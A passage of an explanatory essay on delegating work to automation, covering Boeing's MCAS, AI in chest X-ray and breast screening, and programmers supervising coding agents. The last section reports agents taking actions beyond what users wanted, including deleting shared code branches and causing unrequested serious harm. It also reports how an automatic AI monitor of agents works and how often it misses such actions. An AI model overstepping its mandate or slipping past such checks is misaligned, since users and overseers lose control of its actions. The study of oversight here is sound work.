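Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much (by 5.5 degrees or more, according to Boeing). It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilot to hold the nose up with the column.

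The FAA also required a working alert for when the vanes disagree. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in a later update. Neither aircraft that crashed had a working alert.

Before the crashes, pilots moving from an older 737 to the MAX needed no simulator training, and many had only a short computer course. The FAA now requires every MAX pilot to train in a simulator. There they see MCAS operate, deal with false readings from a vane and practise turning the stabiliser wheel by hand.

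| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Full control for one roll and 5g pull-up | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, repeatedly | One command each time, which the column can counter |
| Sensors | Position, terrain and performance data, with an allowance for errors | One vane | Two vanes, which must agree |
| Disclosure | Pilots know about it and may see a cue before it acts | No description in the crew manual | Manuals and training cover it |
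| Override | Pilot can override it or turn it off | Thumb switches interrupt it, cutout switches stop it | Same switches, and the column is enough |
| Training | Test pilots tried it in flight before it entered service | None on MCAS | Compulsory simulator session |

Auto GCAS has far more authority than MCAS had, so taking control doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. But Auto GCAS takes control for only one manoeuvre, which the pilot would also choose. The original MCAS could repeat its command indefinitely while the pilot was plainly trying to do the opposite.

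The comparison of sensors is less favourable to Auto GCAS than the table may suggest. Using several kinds of data doesn't give the system a backup for each. A wrong position would make it compare the flight path with the wrong ground, and an allowance for small errors doesn't protect against a large one. This is one reason the pilot's override matters on the F-16 as well.

### Concealment or bad design?

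The House committee described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. It found that Boeing had warned in a 2013 company document that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to approve leaving MCAS out of the crew manual, and the agency did.

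In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements by not disclosing that MCAS could operate at low speeds. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so Boeing's admission doesn't settle what he intended.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, had earlier denied that the company had hidden MCAS from airlines, and maintained that the system had met Boeing's design and certification standards. In Boeing's view, pilots didn't need a separate description of MCAS because it worked in the background, in conditions they would rarely meet, and they already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing had made mistakes.

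The argument about MCAS working in the background left out what pilots would see when the system went wrong. It would have been fairly sound if MCAS had acted only when it should. Much the same reasoning applies to stability control, which helps drivers who have never heard of it.

MCAS's design was a more basic failure than its secrecy, which can't explain the crashes on its own. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before its crash knew nothing about MCAS and landed safely, while the Ethiopian crew had the bulletin and still crashed. Comparing the two vanes would probably have prevented both accidents even if no pilot had ever heard of MCAS, since the Lion Air vane was wrong by about 21 degrees and the Ethiopian one by nearly 60, both far beyond the new limit.

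But concealment helped the design survive. Had FAA officials known that MCAS had become stronger and could act at low speed, they might have asked what would happen if a vane failed. Airlines might have demanded training if they had known, and a simulator session with a realistic sensor fault could have exposed the problem before passengers flew on the aircraft. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the false assumptions about pilots, the missing guidance, and errors by maintenance staff and both Lion Air crews.

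### What pilots need to know

Pilots don't need to think about systems like these during normal flight. An F-16 pilot gains nothing by considering on every dive whether to rely on Auto GCAS, and an unconscious pilot can't consider it. But pilots do need to be able to recognise when the system is acting wrongly and stop it. Comparing two systems that differ in so many ways can't prove this as an experiment could, but the sequence of events in both crashes supports it.

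A paragraph about MCAS in a manual would not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, even though pilots now had the bulletin. To recognise the fault, pilots had to notice a wheel turning slowly beside their knee while the control column shook and the instruments disagreed, so it matters that they practise with all these symptoms together.

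The pilot must also be able to fly the aircraft after stopping the system. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches, but by then the stabiliser was out of position and the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand.

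## Radiologists and the division of breast-screening work

Unlike a pilot about to hit the ground, a radiologist reading an X-ray has time to decide whether to rely on a machine. Hospitals that use AI therefore usually show the radiologist its answer and let them decide, image by image, how far to trust it. A hospital could instead decide in advance which images the AI handles and which go to people, much as the AI in the photograph experiment passed on images it was unsure about. An experiment with professional radiologists suggests why that might work better, and two large breast-screening studies have tested versions of it with real patients.

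### An AI that beat most radiologists but didn't help them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford University's hospitals from chest X-rays. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. For each medical condition, they rated its likelihood on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

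The AI, called CheXpert, gives a probability for each condition. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It doesn't receive the clinical history, so the radiologists sometimes had information that it lacked. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of every answer by its agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

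The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was in the middle. A perfect reasoner would never do worse on average with extra information, so the radiologists must have used the predictions wrongly.

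### Two mistakes in using the AI's information

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to themselves. Their model works with odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4:

log(*new odds*) = 0.88 × log(*own odds*) + 0.26 × log(*strength of the AI's evidence*)

Someone who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's evidence favours it by 16 to 1. If that evidence is entirely new, the chance should rise to 80%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only about 38%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

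Automation neglect can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse, because moving too little in the right direction is still an improvement. Their second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the chance at 60%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30%. That is twice the usual rate, so it can seem like more evidence for the condition, and the radiologist becomes more confident. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow. The AI adds a lower estimate of how strongly the shadow points to the condition, which may be a reason to become less confident.

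The researchers estimate that the AI's evidence pointed the wrong way like this in 22.5% of assessments, and radiologists were less accurate on those when they saw it. This is a problem for training that simply encourages people to trust a better machine, because giving the AI more weight would correct the first mistake but move radiologists further in the wrong direction whenever they made the second.

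About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI, and neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin's re-analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well, so this metaknowledge seems to matter for experts too.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

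The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to decide whether to send the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That arrangement leads to fewer costly mistakes than having radiologists read everything, and saves $4.90 of their time per patient.

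This follows from the two mistakes. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with the AI. Because they don't, the AI does better alone when it is confident, and radiologists do better alone when it isn't.

But no clinic has tried this policy. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the AI's doubtful cases might read them differently. The calculation also handles each condition separately, while an AI may be confident about one condition and unsure about another on the same X-ray, in which case a radiologist would have to look at the image anyway.

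Radiologists' use of AI may also change with practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for spotting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right or just become readier to accept its answers, since more agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy and patients' death rate didn't change.

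### One reader or two

Breast screening suits this kind of division because nearly all the images are normal. European programmes generally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although they find cancer in only about one woman in 200. Many countries are also short of radiologists.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The AI, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the images before turning on the marks, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding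 was obviously a false alarm.

The scores separated the women well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported what radiologists found among the first 40,000 or so women screened with AI:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
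| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

The whole trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest results, on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

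| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using the AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that a rate up to 20% higher would be acceptable, so the trial met its main goal of showing that screening with AI was not unacceptably worse on interval cancers, but it did not show that it was better.

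Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), takes the kinds of cancer found as a sign of real benefit, because most of the extra ones were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The AI also didn't lead radiologists to find more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are least likely to become dangerous. Only later screening rounds can show how many women benefited.

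### Decision referral in Germany

The German PRAIM study used decision referral, in which an AI classifies an examination only when its confidence is high. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but the radiologist did not see this at first. If the radiologist called one of these normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The AI left the remaining examinations unclassified.

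Two radiologists still read every examination. At least one of them used the AI's software for the 260,739 women in the AI group, and neither used it for the 201,079 women in the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

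The study wasn't randomised, which matters more than usual because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI's software, and some chose after seeing the AI's tag. Those radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI's software and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the new software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group, and the difference in cancers found was only 0.4 per 1,000.

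The correction gave most weight to comparisons in which the same pairs of radiologists had worked both with and without the AI. The correction seems sound, since a check using a pretend treatment found almost no effect, as it should have. But the study's result depends on this correction, unlike MASAI's, and some of the study's researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

### What routing did and what the marks did

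Both studies combined routing, which determines how much human attention an image gets, with marks and alerts, which show the reader where to look. A third study, ScreenTrustCAD, by Dembrower and Strand (2023), separates the two better. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of about 55,000 Swedish women, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. The researchers could then work out what one radiologist and the AI would have found together.

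| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists per examination | One or two | Two | One, plus the AI |
| What the first readers saw | Risk score, then marks | Normal tag, or an alert after a normal reading | Nothing from the AI |
| Change in cancers found | +29% | +18% | +4% |

Routing explains MASAI's lighter workload, because most mammograms had one reader instead of two, but it doesn't easily explain the extra cancers detected. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so dropping the second reader should, if anything, reduce detection slightly.

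Two radiologists read the images of women with a score of 10, as they would have without the AI, and this group had 85% of the cancers in the early results. Most of the extra cancers were probably in this group. Radiologists may have found them because of the marks, or because the high score made them look harder. The trial's designers wanted the score to have this effect, and hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms. The score therefore both routed the images and influenced the radiologists, and these effects can't be separated in MASAI.

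In PRAIM, radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist might have caught some of them. ScreenTrustCAD also suggests that most of the gain comes from showing radiologists the AI's findings, since detection rose by only 4% when an AI replaced one reader and the other couldn't see its results. The three studies used different software and populations, so subtracting one result from another would give false precision. Still, most of the reduction in work seems to come from routing, while radiologists seem to find most of the extra cancers with the help of marks and alerts.

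This can be reconciled with the chest X-ray experiment, in which showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't help, because the harm in that experiment came largely from uncertain predictions. PRAIM's radiologists never saw such predictions, and MASAI's saw marks only on the riskier images, after they had looked for themselves. Unlike a probability of 30%, a mark also gives the radiologist a specific place to check again.

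### Who answers for a missed cancer

When a screening programme delegates a job to an AI and the AI misses a cancer, it is unclear who is responsible. MASAI and PRAIM largely avoided this question by having at least one radiologist read every examination and make the final decision. Lång and colleagues call this a practical way to meet legal requirements, given the uncertainty about letting an AI read alone. That uncertainty would apply to the policy Agarwal and colleagues favour, because some patients would get no human reader.

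In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. If nobody had read those examinations, the programme would have missed all 20 cancers and might have had to explain to the women why no doctor had looked at their images. The researchers estimate that it would still have found 16.7% more cancers overall than standard double reading, with 15% fewer recalls and less than half the reading.

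A human signature isn't a complete safeguard either. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Among examinations tagged as normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI's software, and 2.3 when neither did. These rates are based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose which software to use, so the difference may not be real. But it is consistent with the tag making radiologists less careful, in which case they would be answering for decisions that were mostly the AI's.

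The best evidence on missed cancers is MASAI's interval-cancer rate, which was no higher when only one radiologist read most women's scans. This result should reassure patients more than any rule about who signs the report, though it doesn't settle who is liable.

### Losing practice on routine images

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, names breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. But radiologists who read fewer routine images may lose the skill to read them without help, or never acquire it. The closest evidence of this risk comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before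 and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same months, so AI may not have caused the whole drop.

The MASAI trial allows a rough check of how radiologists' detection of breast cancer changed over time, with and without AI. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with the AI, so the same people read for both groups. Subtracting the early results from the final ones gives the later detection rates. Without AI, the radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women at first and about 4.6 later, a drop that could easily be chance. With AI, the rate rose from 6.1 to about 7.2. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were getting used to the AI and perhaps trusting it more.

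This offers little reassurance to a hospital that uses AI all the time. The trial recruited for only 20 months, and random assignment gave radiologists regular practice without the AI. Nearly all of them also had years of experience from before it was introduced. A hospital could provide similar practice by setting aside some sessions without AI, which would also reveal any decline in skill. Trainees are a harder problem, because those who start work after the AI is introduced have no earlier skill to maintain. MASAI let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone, and hospitals would need to find a way to give newcomers that experience.

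### Other populations and newer software

MASAI took place at one Swedish centre with one make of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sweden recalls few women by international standards, and the researchers didn't record ethnicity, although up to 35% of the women eligible had an immigrant background. PRAIM was more varied, with five makes of machine and 119 radiologists, and detection rose among women with dense breasts and those with non-dense breasts. But neither study shows how AI would perform in, for example, a country where screening is new and many cancers are already advanced.

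The newest evidence from outside Sweden is from Norway, where *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) tested two versions of an AI on past mammograms. The older version, 1.7, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, close to the 85% in MASAI's early results with Transpara 1.7. The newer version raised this to 93.5%, but both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers. An update can therefore make an AI better at flagging the cancers that radiologists already find without making it better at flagging the ones they miss.

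A hospital also can't assume that a score means the same thing everywhere. Transpara's makers had set it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI only 7.2% received one. If the share is lower than planned, fewer women get a second reader. A hospital would need to check the score on its own past patients before using it to divide the work, and again after each update.

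## Programmers who delegate to AI agents

AI coding agents are harder to judge than an AI that scores mammograms. The mammogram AI does one job, and a hospital can test each new version on past patients' mammograms before relying on it. Coding agents do many jobs, some much better than others, and their makers release new versions every few months. They also take actions. When a programmer describes a task in ordinary language, the agent reads the project's files, plans the work, edits the code and runs commands, using the result of each step to choose the next.

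The programmer can reject the agent's plan before work starts or interrupt the agent while it works. The agent may also stop and use a permission prompt to ask the programmer to allow one particular action, such as running a command that deletes a folder. Afterwards, the programmer can run tests and read the diff, a list of every line that changed. But if the agent read a file of passwords or deleted a database, the diff may not show it.

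To answer a permission prompt, a programmer has to predict what one command will do, often in the middle of something else, and another prompt may follow seconds later. When programmers delegate a bounded piece of work instead, they decide once what the agent should produce, which files and systems it may touch, and how to check the result. The agent can then take 50 or 500 steps within those limits without asking for permission.

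### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve actions one by one unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

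Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. But both figures are averages, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. The comparison covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

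Programmers most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers didn't usually interrupt because they had caught something dangerous.

People who see permission prompts almost always approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97%. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, because the programmer can compare it with what they wanted.

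Approving every action also requires many decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions on average, so someone who approved everything would approve about 40 actions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Permission prompts therefore concern the part of the work that people have mostly handed over.

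### What an approval rate can't show

An approval rate of 97% doesn't mean that people approve carelessly. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who judges every prompt perfectly will approve 99.9% of them, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approves every prompt without reading it. To tell these people apart, researchers need to know which commands were dangerous, just as the Fort Sill researchers knew which slides contained a soldier. Logs seldom record this, and they don't show whether the person read the prompt or whether the command caused damage a week later.

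Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check, in which a separate AI model examines the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

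The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their company's data. Anthropic also sells the product. Still, this is better evidence than an approval rate, because the researchers knew the right answer to every prompt they scored.

### Replacing the prompt with an automatic check

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without asking, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Other actions go to the automatic check. It receives the user's instructions and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete versions of the code on a shared server, the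 check should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, though users can choose other modes. Built-in assistance now handles by default a choice that programmers used to make explicitly dozens of times a day.

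In an early evaluation, the check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic conceded that the check might make things worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

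Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Careful reviewers who don't read the prompts

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, which was not significantly different. Even when the agent was going to read passwords or other sensitive files, 21% of developers often approved the action without close review.

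Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These developers may have been watching the agent's work instead, but we can't tell from the survey. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can also be sensible.

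Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Checking the goal before work begins could prevent some of the more common problems, but approving commands one at a time probably wouldn't.

Developers also adjusted the agent's independence to the work less than one might expect. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2.1%. Some of the remaining 70% could come from individual developers matching independence to the task in their own ways.

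Although 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

These are people's own reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because people had finished too quickly.

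### Expertise, trust and understanding

Expertise in the problem seems to matter more than a programming background. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an AI used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise at the task. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language. Novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

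Experts also delegated more with each instruction, setting off about 12 actions compared with five for novices. But the AI rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of what people understood after working with an agent. The researchers watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes using an agent to build a model that would predict which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left. The agent tended to invent a measure of leaving from certain facts about employees, then use the same facts to predict that measure, so the model looked very accurate without predicting who would leave.

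Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it. Two participants had asked agents to check the work, and the agents also missed the flaw.

People who stayed more involved understood their work better but finished less of it. The seven who understood most completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood least. Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built and novices averaged 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed everything to several agents and run out of time before looking at the result.

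Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results, but their results were no more complete or valid. Seven of the 12 novices left more to the agent than they had said they would. These findings are suggestive at best, because the study had only 20 participants and one task, and newer models have surpassed the one it used.

### What people want to keep for themselves

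Some reasons for not delegating have little to do with accuracy. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting it would take more effort. Both reasons fit the delegation rule, which counts the time and effort of using the machine. But 51% kept work for themselves because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This is not necessarily disuse, because programmers who work more slowly now may become better at checking an agent later.

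People outside programming make similar distinctions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses of agents, nine per person. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or their profession. People who trusted the agent or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less. Many were happy for an agent to do much of the work if they kept some involvement or the final say. The situations were imagined, and the study by Ma and colleagues suggests people may delegate differently in practice.

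### Competence that changes within months

Lessons about where an AI fails stop being useful once it no longer fails there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how unevenly coding agents perform on the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching over an AI model while it learns) but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

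A programmer who nearly always succeeds might seem to have no reason to use an agent that succeeds 46% of the time. But if they can recognise a failure and then do the task themselves, trying the agent first saves time on average when

*chance of success* × *time the task would take* > *time spent instructing and checking*

Suppose a task would take the programmer three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work take one. At March's success rate, the agent saves 41 minutes of work on average but takes 60 to instruct and check, so the programmer should keep the task. At October's rate, seven months later, it saves 83 minutes, so they should delegate. If the rates for particular kinds of work also applied to a three-hour task, the agent would save 142 minutes on monitoring but only 45 on serving code, so only the monitoring would be worth delegating.

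Personal experience is a slow way to learn these rates. An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks has about a one in four chance of failing at least seven of its first ten, which would make it look much like March's version. Ten such tasks represent 20 to 40 hours of human work, and by the time a programmer has delegated that much, a new version may be out. OpenAI's overall figures also depend on what people asked the agents to do, so part of the improvement could come from a change in the tasks.

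Use of AI agents is growing quickly. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* says that median use of its agent Codex among the company's researchers, measured by output, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that most users at the company ran agents sparingly and hesitantly, while a few managed many at once. In more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, a person still had to intervene at least once.

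Better agents can also make supervision harder to learn, because rarer failures give people less practice at catching them. Programmers could keep a few tasks with known answers and try them on each new version. They could also base their decisions on how much effort checking takes and how easily they can undo mistakes, which depend more on the task than on the agent.

### Dividing up one feature

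Suppose an online shop wants customers to be able to download a list of their past orders. The programmer divides the feature into four parts:

| Part | Checking the result | Undoing a mistake | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn orders into a spreadsheet | Tests compare it with known orders in seconds | Restore the old code | Agent |
| Build the download page | Look at the page and click the button | Restore the old code | Agent |
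| Let customers see only their own orders | Slow, since the flaw may not appear in normal use | Nobody can recall leaked data | Programmer writes it, and a colleague reviews it |
| Convert old orders in the live database | Compare totals before and after on a copy | Restore a backup, perhaps losing new orders | Agent writes and tests it on a copy, programmer runs it on the live data |

Restoring the old access rule takes seconds but doesn't undo a leak, so the programmer has to ask whether both the code change and its consequences are reversible. The programmer treats writing the database conversion, which is safe on a copy, as a separate task from running it on real orders.

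The agent works with made-up customer data and has no password for the live database, so most of its commands can't do lasting damage. It needs to ask the programmer only before running the few that could. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If the share were similar in Claude Code, a programmer with 40 actions per session would face about one such decision every three sessions, which is few enough to consider each one carefully.

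Only parts of this advice have been tested directly. The experiment with paid testers supports using an automatic check rather than relying on people to read a long series of prompts. It didn't test whether people judge better when they see only a few important prompts, although the testers' higher catch rate early in a session suggests they might.

The case for dividing work by how easily people can check and undo it rests on reasoning and on what developers say they want. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more independence, 66% of 175 answers mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions or ways to reverse mistakes. The researchers hypothesize that people make better decisions when they can preview an action's effects, but they leave this for future studies to test.

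The evidence for splitting a task into smaller parts is mixed. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the five people who explored the data and broke the problem down finished an average of 18% of the required work, while those who pasted the whole task into the agent finished 82%. The five scored somewhat higher for validity, but four of them were experts, who might have done better with any method. None of these studies taught programmers how to divide work and then tested them again with a newer agent.
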